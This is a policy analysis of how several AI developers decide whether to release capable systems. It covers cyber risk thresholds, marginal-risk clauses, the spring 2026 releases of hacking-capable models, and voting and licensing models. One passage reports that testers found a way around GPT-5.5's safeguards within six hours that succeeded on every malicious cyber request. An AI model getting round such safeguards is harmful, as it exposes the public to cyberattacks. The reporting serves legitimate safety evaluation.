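Companies that agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether to release it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading developers' cyber rules, which define when a company must apply stronger safeguards.

| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards for hacking ability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | The model can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities |
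| OpenAI, "Critical" level | The model can do this against many hardened real-world systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic | No threshold |

OpenAI's rule depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm it would add, so the same ability can trigger OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's rule. Anthropic listed cyber attacks as a category whose threshold it would set later, but it dropped the category in February 2026 without setting one. It still tests for the ability to carry out such attacks.

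Differences like these consistently tilt each company's decisions and can undo the effect of correlation, so five developers count as one only if they share both their errors and their standards. Suppose five developers make exactly the same errors, so that ρ is 1, but set their bars at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The one with the lowest bar releases a system whenever any of the others does. At a D of 2, it does so 16% of the time, compared with 2.3% if all five had their bar at zero. With independent errors and the same spread of bars, at least one developer releases the system 24% of the time.

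Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a shared procedure for measuring it. For cyber attacks, they would multiply the expected number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the result with the expected harm without the model. A common minimum would raise the lowest bars, and a shared procedure would make developers' judgments more correlated. Both changes reduce wrong releases, as long as the procedure doesn't systematically miss some kind of risk.

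The measurement would be rough. The researchers' baseline for global cybercrime damage is 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% range from 100 billion to 1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to 16.6 billion. If two developers started from these two figures, their estimates would differ by a factor of 30 before they tested anything. The other numbers in the cyber model are the researchers' own provisional assumptions, and for biological weapons they concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a minimum.

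A wider survey shows the same variety, along with some common gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies have different strengths.

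The companies' weaknesses overlap more. Most of the twelve scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable. The grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Still, if few companies have a procedure for finding dangers outside the familiar categories, they are more likely to miss the same ones, which is the worst form of correlation for either arrangement.

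### When one release justifies the next

Developers' decisions can also depend on one another directly. A company that argues from "marginal risk" asks how much danger its release adds to what other companies' systems already create. If a rival has released a comparable system, the added danger may look small.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause of this kind. That version dates from April 2025 and was still the one that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of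 severe harm", and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic rebuilt its policy around a similar concern in February 2026. The July 2026 version defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that "the risks imposed by our systems in particular are relatively lower" after accounting for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Normally the chief executive and one responsible officer decide, but if this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

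Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the unilateralist's curse, as described by a developer that can itself act unilaterally. Anthropic's preferred remedy is for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes the same diagnosis, stating that certain precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This passage describes when those precautions work and does not itself permit the company to relax any. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the latest.

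Clauses like OpenAI's don't change the chance of a first wrong release, but they can lead to more releases after it. Suppose one of five developers with independent errors has released a system with a D of 2, and the other four have held back and would continue to do so without the clause. Under the clause, each of the four reasons that three-quarters of the harm will happen anyway, which lowers the D of its own release from 2 to 0.5. If they keep their existing estimates, each then has a 29% chance of releasing, and the chance that at least one of them does is 75%.

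Whether following another developer's release is a mistake depends on how much harm the later releases add. If the first release has already made a dangerous ability available to everyone, a second adds little harm. But a government or a company can withdraw one system more easily than five, so each further release makes the first mistake harder to correct. The followers may also overestimate how much harm is already unavoidable, and they have a commercial reason to do so.

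OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has actually released a system, but Anthropic's definition has no such requirement, so a company could in principle apply the argument to systems it only expects from others. Several companies could then each release because they expected the rest to, even though none thought a release was good in itself. Anthropic makes this harder by promising to report when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

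Developers' influence on one another can also raise standards. If all the other developers of such models can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic commits to matching them, and to delaying its own models until it can. It also promises a serious effort to adopt any better safeguard that a competitor uses at similar cost. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Stelling and colleagues are more worried that standards could slip at several companies together, since these companies now measure their risk against competitors.

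### Who decided in the spring of 2026?

In one real case, several developers each had to decide whether to release the first AI models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it from the public. The other main releases followed within nine weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | More than 40 chosen organisations |
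| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers |
| Between 14 April and 9 June | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Paying ChatGPT users, and later software developers |
| 9 June | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | The general public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | A small group of defenders and infrastructure companies |

Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview from general release was that the model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Its policy had no cyber threshold, so the company's leaders made the decision using their own judgment, not a written rule. The decision was also less of a reversal than it seemed because, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

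One week later OpenAI restricted a model too, GPT-5.4-Cyber, but it was hardly copying Anthropic's caution. Axios had reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was already finalising such a model for a small group. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI judged its existing safeguards good enough for broad release of its ordinary models, and expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more powerful models coming soon.

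GPT-5.5 was the result of that judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* describes tests by internal and external attackers and feedback from nearly 200 early users before the launch. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the UK institute then found the model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. The institute had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level puzzles, so its two scores for that model differed by more than the scores of the two models.

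From that launch until 9 June, the public could use a model with roughly the same abilities as the one Anthropic was withholding. In that sense, the more permissive developer did determine the outcome. Anthropic's head of testing for dangerous capabilities, Logan Graham, had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release such models. OpenAI took about two months at most.

However, the two companies' releases differed somewhat. Anterola and colleagues account for the difference by multiplying a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, less for one restricted to selected users, and possibly more for one with published weights. Safeguards also change the expected harm, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered the public a model without them. The comparison therefore depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards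 worked. The institute's researchers needed only six hours to develop a way around them that succeeded on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI updated its defences, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

OpenAI's release may have prompted or hurried Anthropic's, but the public record does not establish that it did. The timing would fit a marginal risk argument, but Anthropic had announced in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had suitable safeguards, and in June it said that it had them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, and Fable 5 passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic deliberately made this filter cautious at first, so it also diverts some legitimate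 work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported Anthropic's acknowledgement that without safeguards the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". Within days of the release, the US government had intervened against both models.

The sequence also doesn't prove that anyone made a wrong release. The most permissive developer is sometimes right. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, then released it nine months later because the harms it had feared had not appeared, and by then others had built alternatives. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have been needlessly careful with Mythos Preview, or might have lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of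 Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If so, part of the ability was available before either company made its release decision.

Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they objected that a private company was choosing alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They also said it hadn't published enough information, such as how often the model raised false alarms, for outsiders to check its choice. Anthropic's restraint gave the organisations it chose a head start of at most nine weeks over the public in using a model of this class, and OpenAI's decision determined how much of that time they got.

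## Would developers who understand the problem do as well as one regulator?

In theory, they could do better, because the curse affects developers who take their own estimates at face value. Five developers who each require an estimate of at least 1.13 before releasing make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one equally skilled regulator. But if even one of the five keeps its threshold at zero, the group makes more wrong releases than the regulator, and competition gives each company a reason to do that.

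### What the others' restraint reveals

Suppose a developer puts the value of releasing a new system slightly above zero and doesn't know what its competitors think. Its decision makes much difference only if no competitor would release the same kind of system anyway, which would mean that they all put the value below zero. In that case, the developer is the most optimistic of the group and has probably overrated the system.

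A developer can work this out without talking to anyone. In the example of five developers with a system worth −1, the one that estimated +0.3 would have held back if it had considered what its competitors' decisions not to release would imply about the system's value.

Sensible bidders guard against the winner's curse in the same way, by bidding less than they estimate the goods are worth. Economists call this bid shading.

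### How high each developer should set its bar

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this calls for. They assumed independent errors and the same bell curve of true values as in the earlier payoff calculations. They also assumed that every agent knows these facts, knows how many others can act, and knows that all of them use the same threshold for acting. Under these assumptions, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

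If every developer uses the threshold T, at least one releases a system when V + m is above T, where m is the largest of the N errors. For a given m, the average payoff is φ(T − m), the height of the bell curve at that point, so the best T maximizes the average of φ(T − m) over all values of m. This T is 1.13 for five developers, about 1.5 for ten and about 1.8 for twenty.

These thresholds are almost the same as the average overshoot of the highest estimate, which is 1.16 for five developers, so the higher thresholds cancel the group's optimism. Because the highest of five estimates also varies less than a single estimate, five careful developers behave like one unbiased judge with two-thirds of the usual noise.

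| | Wrong release, D = 1 | Wrong release, D = 2 | Wrong block, value +1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 16% | 2.3% | 16% | 0.28 |
| 5 naive developers | 58% | 11% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| 5 developers with a bar of 1.13 | 8.0% | 0.44% | 5.1% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote of 5 | 3.1% | 0.01% | 3.1% | 0.35 |

The "tallest decides" rule and the regulator both have an average payoff of 0.28. As Bostrom and colleagues found, the rule comes close to the threshold method, which averages 0.33. To match the threshold method, a lone regulator would need a noise of about 0.66, which requires roughly 2.3 times as much evidence as one developer has.

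The developers don't need to find the exact threshold to match the regulator on wrong releases. For five developers, a bar of 0.83 is enough when D is 1, 0.61 when D is 2, and 0.46 when D is 3.

The best bar also depends on how independent the developers' errors are. If all five made identical errors, a developer would learn nothing new from the others' restraint, and the best bar would be zero. A bar of 1.13 would then block 55% of systems worth +1.

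### Why following one's own signal is not an equilibrium

Game theorists have studied a simpler version of the problem, usually described in terms of juries, in which each agent's evidence is either favourable or unfavourable. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, any one juror can force an acquittal, just as any one developer can force a release. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that when jurors take this into account, a unanimity rule can lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

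The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies a model to the unilateralist's curse in which a release is equally likely to be good or bad. Each of N agents gets an independent signal that is right with probability p, and they all want the same outcome. In the simplest case, making a bad release is as bad as withholding a good one.

Suppose every developer releases the system if its own signal is favourable. A developer with a favourable signal then asks what follows if its choice matters. The other N − 1 signals must all be unfavourable, and one of them cancels its own. The probability that the release is good is therefore

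1/(1 + [p/(1 − p)]^(N−2)).

With signals that are 75% accurate, this probability is 25% for three developers and 3.6% for five. A developer who expects the others to follow their own signals would therefore do better to hold back despite its own signal, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to follow their own signal.

But holding back regardless of the signal is not an equilibrium either. If every developer did that, none could infer anything about the others' signals from the fact that they hadn't released. A developer with a favourable signal would again have a 75% chance of being right, and should release.

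The way out is for each developer to release only some of the time when its signal is favourable. Call that probability r. Another developer holds back from a good system with probability 1 − pr and from a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − p)r. In equilibrium, the others' silence must be just discouraging enough to cancel one favourable signal:

[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − pr)/(1 − (1 − p)r)]^(N−1) = 1.

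For 15 developers with 75% accurate signals, r is about 15%.

The randomness seems odd because companies do not decide releases by chance. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, removed it by letting signals vary in strength, so that each agent acts only on signals beyond a cutoff. A developer would then act on only the strongest 15% of its favourable signals.

### Many rational developers against one decider

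The table gives the equilibrium when signals are 75% accurate. The last column shows how often a wrong release would occur if each developer followed its own signal.

| Developers | Chance of acting on a favourable signal | Wrong release | Wrong block | Wrong release if naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 6% | 44% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 76% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
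| Very many | almost none | 42% | 19% | almost 100% |

The last row is the limit as N grows and r shrinks, with N × r approaching a constant c. The chance that everyone holds back approaches e^(−c/4) for a bad system and e^(−3c/4) for a good one. The evidence from the others holding back must still cancel a favourable signal, which triples the odds that the system is good, so 3e^(−c/2) = 1 and e^(−c/2) = 1/3. Everyone therefore holds back from a bad system with probability 1/√3, or 58%, so the chance of a wrong release is 42%. A good system is wrongly blocked with probability 1/(3√3), or 19%.

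This reasoning prevents the near-certain disaster that many naive developers would cause, but developers who use it still err more often than one regulator. When good and bad systems are equally common, the developers err 31% of the time on average, compared with 25% for the regulator. Adding developers hardly changes the rate of wrong releases but raises the rate of wrong blocks, just as Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that larger juries can convict more innocent defendants when verdicts must be unanimous.

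The game has other equilibria. In one of them, a single developer follows its own signal and the rest never release. None of the others gains by releasing, because if the chosen developer hasn't released, its signal was unfavourable, which exactly cancels a favourable signal of their own. This is the "tallest decides" rule, and both of its error rates are 25%. Developers who share a goal could therefore adopt it voluntarily, if they could agree on who should decide. A licensing law would make that choice for them, though it would appoint an outsider.

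### If a wrong release is far costlier

Let a wrong release be L times as bad as a wrong block. A favourable signal must now leave the odds of a good system at L to 1 after allowing for the others' silence, so the condition becomes 3e^(−c/2) = L. With very many developers, the chance of a wrong release is then

1 − √(L/3),

and the chance of a wrong block is (L/3)^(3/2).

A lone decider with the same signal can only follow it or ignore it. Following it is better as long as L, the number of times worse a wrong release is than a wrong block, is below 3, and both error rates then stay at 25%. Many rational developers can become more cautious by degrees, because each can release on only some of its favourable signals. Once L reaches about 1.7, they make fewer wrong releases than the lone decider. When L is 2, they release 18% of bad systems but block 54% of good ones. The lone decider still does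 better when both kinds of error are weighed.

When L is above 3, a signal that is only 75% accurate never justifies a release, so both arrangements amount to a ban. Comparing them for catastrophes therefore requires much more accurate signals. If L is 100 and signals are 99.5% accurate, a market with very many rational developers makes a wrong release 0.35% of the time but blocks half of all good systems. The lone decider makes a wrong release 0.5% of the time and blocks only 0.5% of good systems.

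Developers who understand the problem can make fewer wrong releases than one regulator, even in the model least favorable to them, but in doing so they make many more wrong blocks.

### Why the two models disagree

Five careful developers make fewer errors of both kinds than one decider in the bell-curve model, but they have a higher combined error rate in the yes-or-no model. The results differ because the models differ in how strong a single developer's evidence can be.

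A favourable signal that is 75% accurate can never outweigh many equally well-informed competitors holding back. If estimates instead follow a bell curve, one can be high enough to remain convincing even though everyone else held back. Developers can therefore wait for an estimate that high, which good systems produce far more often than bad ones.

Duggan and Martinelli proved that under a unanimity rule, some chance of error remains no matter how large the jury is, provided the evidence has limited strength. Their exact condition bounds a ratio of hazard rates, and it holds whenever no juror can become almost certain of guilt or innocence. Normally distributed errors do not meet this condition, and with them the average payoff for careful developers keeps rising with their number, reaching about 0.35 for twenty developers.

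The yes-or-no model may be more accurate for AI when the danger is a rare failure. A few thousand test prompts without a failure can be only modestly reassuring, and no result from an ordinary test suite would outweigh several competitors' refusals to release. The bell-curve model looks more reasonable when a test can settle whether an AI system has a specific ability.

### What people do in experiments

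All of this assumes that people reason correctly, which Bostrom and colleagues doubted. They pointed out that people are at best rough approximations of ideal reasoners and that the value of a real decision is seldom a single number. They concluded that the threshold method would usually be infeasible.

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave when any one of them can impose a risky event on everybody. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Everyone in a group had the same goal but different information.

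People acted alone too often. Many imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back from an event that seemed desirable. They still usually acted too often, but the fear of sole blame reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

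One of the money games shows how far people can be from the right threshold. A prize was in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose B. Each member privately received a hint pointing to one box and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the hint was right. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava simulated the game on a computer and fitted the simulated players to the experimental data.

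| Group size | Confidence that people required | Equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 40 | 77% | 96% |

By Baldava's approximations for a prize of one cent, groups of three came close to the right threshold, but people in groups of 40 hardly adjusted for the larger number. If all 40 required exactly 77%, the group would wrongly open box B about 90% of the time when the prize was in A, compared with about 5% at the equilibrium threshold.

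Raising the prize to a dollar made people about 4.4 percentage points more cautious. By Baldava's formulas, people in a group of five would then require about 80% confidence on average before acting, close to the equilibrium of about 83%. That is encouraging for AI, where few companies can build the most capable systems and they know that the stakes are high. But people's thresholds varied widely, and any one of them can act without the others. With the spread that Baldava used, the most permissive of five people would act at about 65% confidence.

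Other evidence is more favourable to human reasoning. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people voted under majority or unanimity rules. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The equivalent in AI is a developer that holds back a release despite a favourable test. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* also cites Hendricks and colleagues, who found in 2003 that companies bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well.

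However, auction bidders have more incentive and opportunity to correct their errors than AI developers do. A company that overbids loses its own money and can correct its method before the next sale. An AI company that releases a system that harms everybody bears only part of the harm, and it may not get a chance to learn from the mistake.

The fear of sole blame may also fade once someone else has acted. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of intelligence analysts who believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Their strongest excuse is still that several agencies agreed. A company that releases a dangerous system after a competitor has done so can offer a similar excuse. The motive Lewis and colleagues identified would therefore restrain the first release more than later ones.

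### Do competing companies meet the conditions?

The theory requires developers to share a goal, to know how many others could release, and to trust the others to be equally careful. Companies do not fully meet any of these conditions.

The developers all want to avoid a catastrophe, but each also gains from its own release. If that gain led each of five developers to lower its bar from 1.13 to 0.63, they would wrongly release a system 23% of the time when its D is 1, compared with 16% for one regulator. When D is 2, they would do slightly better than the regulator, at 2.1% against 2.3%. A moderate commercial incentive would therefore remove most of the developers' advantage over the regulator, but it would not make them far worse.

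Miscounting competitors has a similar effect. Suppose twenty developers can release a system but each believes there are only five. With a bar of 1.13, at least one of them wrongly releases it 28% of the time at a D of 1 and 1.7% of the time at a D of 2. Developers do misjudge how soon others will catch up, as Anthropic's Logan Graham did with Mythos Preview.

Trust is the hardest condition to meet. If four of five developers set their bar at 1.13 and the fifth keeps its bar at zero, the group makes a wrong release 21% of the time at a D of 1 and 2.6% at a D of 2, both higher than the regulator's rates. The same would be true with other numbers, because the fifth developer alone errs as often as an equally skilled regulator, and the other four can only add to its mistakes.

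A developer that expects a competitor to release anyway also has less reason to hold back. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) contains a model of this problem for groups in which any member can veto a proposal. Translated to AI, a company gains s for itself by releasing, while all the companies gain b each if every one of them holds back. If each of the others holds back with probability q, holding back is worthwhile only if

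b × q^(N−1) ≥ s.

When the private gain is half the shared one, a company with one competitor must be at least 50% confident that the competitor will hold back. With four competitors, it must be 84% confident in each, and with 19, 96%. With 28 competitors, 50% confidence in each would be enough only if the shared gain were about 270 million times the private one.

The danger of a catastrophe can make b very large, which relaxes this condition. If the shared gain is a thousand times the private one, a company with four competitors needs only 18% confidence in each. But b is the gain as the company sees it. The company most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that underrates the danger, and that company will see b as small or even negative.

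A competitor's silence is also harder to interpret in practice than in the model. A competitor that releases nothing may have judged its system too dangerous, but it may also not have such a system yet, or may lack the computing power to serve customers. A public explanation, such as the one Anthropic gave for withholding Mythos Preview, is more informative, provided that competitors believe it.

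Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argued that society manages the curse well in many areas without requiring anyone to reason perfectly. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on, even if it shows signs of side effects, because many later tests will check for them. Armstrong thought the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. Large technology companies, he concluded, should therefore not rely on their naive first judgment. He thought smaller companies had less need to worry because a government could more easily regulate their products afterwards, but later regulation does not help once model weights have been published.

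Bostrom and colleagues suggested that an agent should act only if it believes most of those able to act would vote in favour, a rule that requires less mathematics than calculating an optimal threshold. The rule helps even if people overestimate how many others agree with them, as long as the most optimistic realise they are at the optimistic end. An AI company could apply it without knowing its competitors' test results, though it would have to accept that its enthusiasm was unusual.

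Scientists have paused research together before. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The microbiologists had announced the pause and their reason for it, so nobody had to infer either from a colleague's silence.

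## Does licensing really leave only one judgment?

Licensing usually leaves more than one judgment. A harmful system is released under licensing only if a developer mistakenly applies to release it and the regulator mistakenly approves it. If developers keep checking their own systems, licensing leads to fewer wrong releases than a regulator deciding alone. If they stop checking and the regulator judges every application from scratch, licensing leads to as many wrong releases as having no regulator. Developers beyond the regulator's reach also make their own release decisions, which licensing can't prevent.

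### Fresh and shared rulings

Suppose there are five developers, a system with a D of 1, and a regulator whose estimates are as noisy as one developer's. All five developers still self-screen, meaning that each decides for itself whether the system is safe enough to submit and applies only if its estimate is above zero. At least one of them applies 58% of the time.

The regulator may assess this kind of system once and give every applicant the same answer. An error in that answer then affects every application. The answer is wrong 16% of the time, so the chance of a wrong release is 0.58 × 0.16, or about 0.09.

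Alternatively, the regulator may judge each application afresh, with a new, independent error each time. A given developer then gets the harmful system onto the market with probability 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.025, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 0.12. That is only slightly higher than with a single ruling for all applicants, because on average just 0.8 developers apply.

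Suppose the developers leave the checking to the regulator and submit everything. With a shared ruling, the regulator alone decides, and the chance of a wrong release is 0.16. With fresh rulings, the chance is 0.58 and the original curse returns, because the regulator makes five independent estimates of the same system and the highest one determines whether it is released.

In general, let a be the probability that a developer applies with a harmful system and r the probability that the regulator approves it. The chance of a wrong release is

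r × [1 − (1 − a)^N] with a shared ruling, and

1 − (1 − a × r)^N with fresh rulings.

If developers submit everything, a is 1, and the formula for fresh rulings becomes the formula for N developers acting alone.

| | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | System worth +1 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-screening, shared ruling | 9.2% | 0.25% | 0.0009% | 16% |
| Self-screening, fresh rulings | 12% | 0.26% | 0.0009% | 0.2% |
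| Everything submitted, shared ruling | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 16% |
| Everything submitted, fresh rulings | 58% | 11% | 0.67% | 0.01% |

Self-screening helps most with the worst systems. At a D of 3, it makes wrong releases more than a hundred times rarer if the regulator's errors are independent of the developers'. Fresh rulings also have an advantage, because a good system that one reviewer underrates gets another chance when the next developer applies.

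Real rulings will usually fall between shared and fresh, because different reviewers in one office use many of the same tests. If the regulator's rulings have a correlation of 0.5 and developers submit everything, the chance of a wrong release at a D of 1 is 41%, the same as for five developers whose errors have that correlation.

A regulator can make one judgment cover all equivalent systems by applying an earlier refusal to each of them unless someone brings new evidence, but it then repeats its mistakes too. It would also have to decide which systems are equivalent. Carpenter and Ezell give the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly.

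### Trying again

A single developer that applies five times can get five fresh rulings, which gives it a 58% chance of getting a system with a D of 1 approved at least once. If five developers submit everything and apply up to three times each, they can get 15 rulings, and the chance rises to 93%.

Resubmission raises the chance of a wrong release even if developers screen themselves. If each of the five developers applies only when its own estimate is above zero, the chance is 12% with one attempt each and 38% with up to five. With unlimited attempts it approaches 58%, and the regulator has only delayed the release. Developers may resubmit in good faith, since one that believes in its system will take a refusal for the regulator's mistake.

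The regulator can remedy this by averaging each new assessment with all the earlier ones of the same system. The average gets closer to the truth with every attempt, so each further application is less likely to succeed. Even if a developer could apply forever, its total chance of approval at a D of 1 would be only about 20%, compared with 16% for a single application.

Reapplying after a real improvement is different, because the system's true value has changed. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in the summer of 2026 with new safeguards. But the regulator then has to judge whether the change removed the danger or only gave the company another chance at approval.

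### Applications are a selected sample

The regulator sees only the systems that developers choose to submit. With the bell curve of true values used earlier, half of all candidate systems are harmful, but if developers screen their own systems first, only a quarter of those submitted are harmful. An application is then evidence in the system's favor, and the regulator should allow for this when setting its bar.

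The regulator should also consider which developers did not apply. The table shows how high the regulator's own estimate must be before approval is worth more than refusal on average. It assumes equal noise, independent errors and equal weight for harm and benefit.

| What the regulator knows | Lowest estimate that justifies approval |
|---|---|
| Developers submit everything | 0 |
| The applicant self-screened, and nothing is known about the others | −0.84 |
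| The applicant self-screened, and four others with the same kind of system chose not to apply | +2.46 |

When four other developers have held back, the regulator has one favourable outside opinion and four unfavourable ones, so it needs a very good result of its own to outweigh them. Unlike a competitor, a regulator can ask a silent company whether it has such a system and what its tests found.

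Relying on self-screening that no longer happens would be dangerous. If the regulator lowers its bar to −0.84 while the developers submit everything, it has a 44% chance of wrongly approving a system with a D of 1, even with a shared ruling.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company starts with a private estimate that is either high or low. It can then run up to two tests, which the regulator also sees, and submit the product or give up at any point. Tests and submissions cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the company but can only accept or reject what the company submits. A product needs one successful test to meet the regulator's standard if the private estimate is high, and two if it is low.

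After one success, a company with the weaker kind of product is tempted to submit it, and the regulator can't tell the two kinds apart. Approving every such product would attract too many weak ones, but refusing them all would lose the good ones. In equilibrium, the regulator refuses some of them, just often enough that companies with weak products don't always apply. So it keeps out the worst products, but among the rest it approves some weak ones and refuses some good ones. The average quality of the products it approves is often exactly its minimum standard.

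Companies submit only a minority of the drugs they test in people to the FDA. Of the 16,723 such drugs for which Carpenter and Ting had reliable data, companies had submitted 2,789, or 16.7%. They had abandoned the others or left them unresolved. A regulator that judged its industry by applications alone would know little about five-sixths of the drugs companies had tested.

The model also predicts that among large companies, which can test cheaply, the bigger ones will produce more mistaken approvals after short testing and fewer after long testing. Carpenter and Ting checked this against later safety warnings and foreign withdrawals. After long testing, larger companies' drugs had fewer problems on both measures, which moderately supports the prediction. The evidence for short testing is weak, with a significant result only in a sample of 18 drugs. The lesson for an AI regulator is that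 the same test record can mean different things from different applicants, depending on what else each could have done before applying.

### When the applicant decides how long to test

An applicant can also choose when to stop collecting evidence. In the basic model in *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), a company pays for research, and everyone sees the results as they come in. The company profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator approves if the probability that the product is good has reached q̂, the cutoff at which approval and rejection are equally attractive.

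The company's best plan is to test until the evidence just reaches q̂ and apply at once, or to give up if the results become too discouraging. Suppose testing costs nothing, delay does no harm and the product starts with a probability q₀ of being good, which is below the cutoff. The company then wins approval with probability q₀/q̂. Every good product gets through, and a bad one gets through with probability

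[q₀/(1 − q₀)] × [(1 − q̂)/q̂].

If a product is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, and the evaluator must be 90% sure it is good to approve it, the evaluator approves 11% of bad products. With a 99% standard, it approves 1%. No test result is false, and the evaluator reads each one correctly. Yet the evaluator gains nothing on average by approving, because the company stops testing exactly when approval and rejection are equally good for the evaluator.

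The solution is for the evaluator to commit to a higher standard before the research starts. If testing is free and delay is harmless, this eliminates both kinds of error. An evaluator that can keep asking for more without commitment does worse, because it demands so much that the company gives up too early. Both would be better off if the evaluator committed in advance to a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise demand.

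But Henry and Ottaviani's result reverses when research or delay is costly enough. Society then does better if the company can test up to q̂ and make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. A stricter evaluator ignores the company's gain from approval and makes the company abandon too many good products. The company's gain matters less for AI catastrophes, since it is small compared with the possible harm to everyone else. The concern about abandoned products still applies, because ruling out rare failures can take hundreds of thousands of test prompts.

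Henry and Ottaviani assume that the company hides nothing. Applicants who can choose which evidence to show have another advantage. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants playing researchers selected their samples much as theory predicted, and always benefited from being able to select them. The evaluators' responses differed significantly from what the theory predicted. An AI regulator could reduce this advantage by choosing the tests itself and fixing their number before anyone sees a result.

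### Would developers keep checking?

Self-screening takes money and time, and a developer may see little reason to spend them on a judgment that the regulator is about to repeat. Relaxing this screening does more damage when the regulator makes fresh rulings than when it makes a shared one. If each of five developers lowers its bar by one unit, on average half of them apply with a system that has a D of 1. The chance of a wrong release then rises from 9% to 15% with a shared ruling, but from 12% to 34% with fresh ones.

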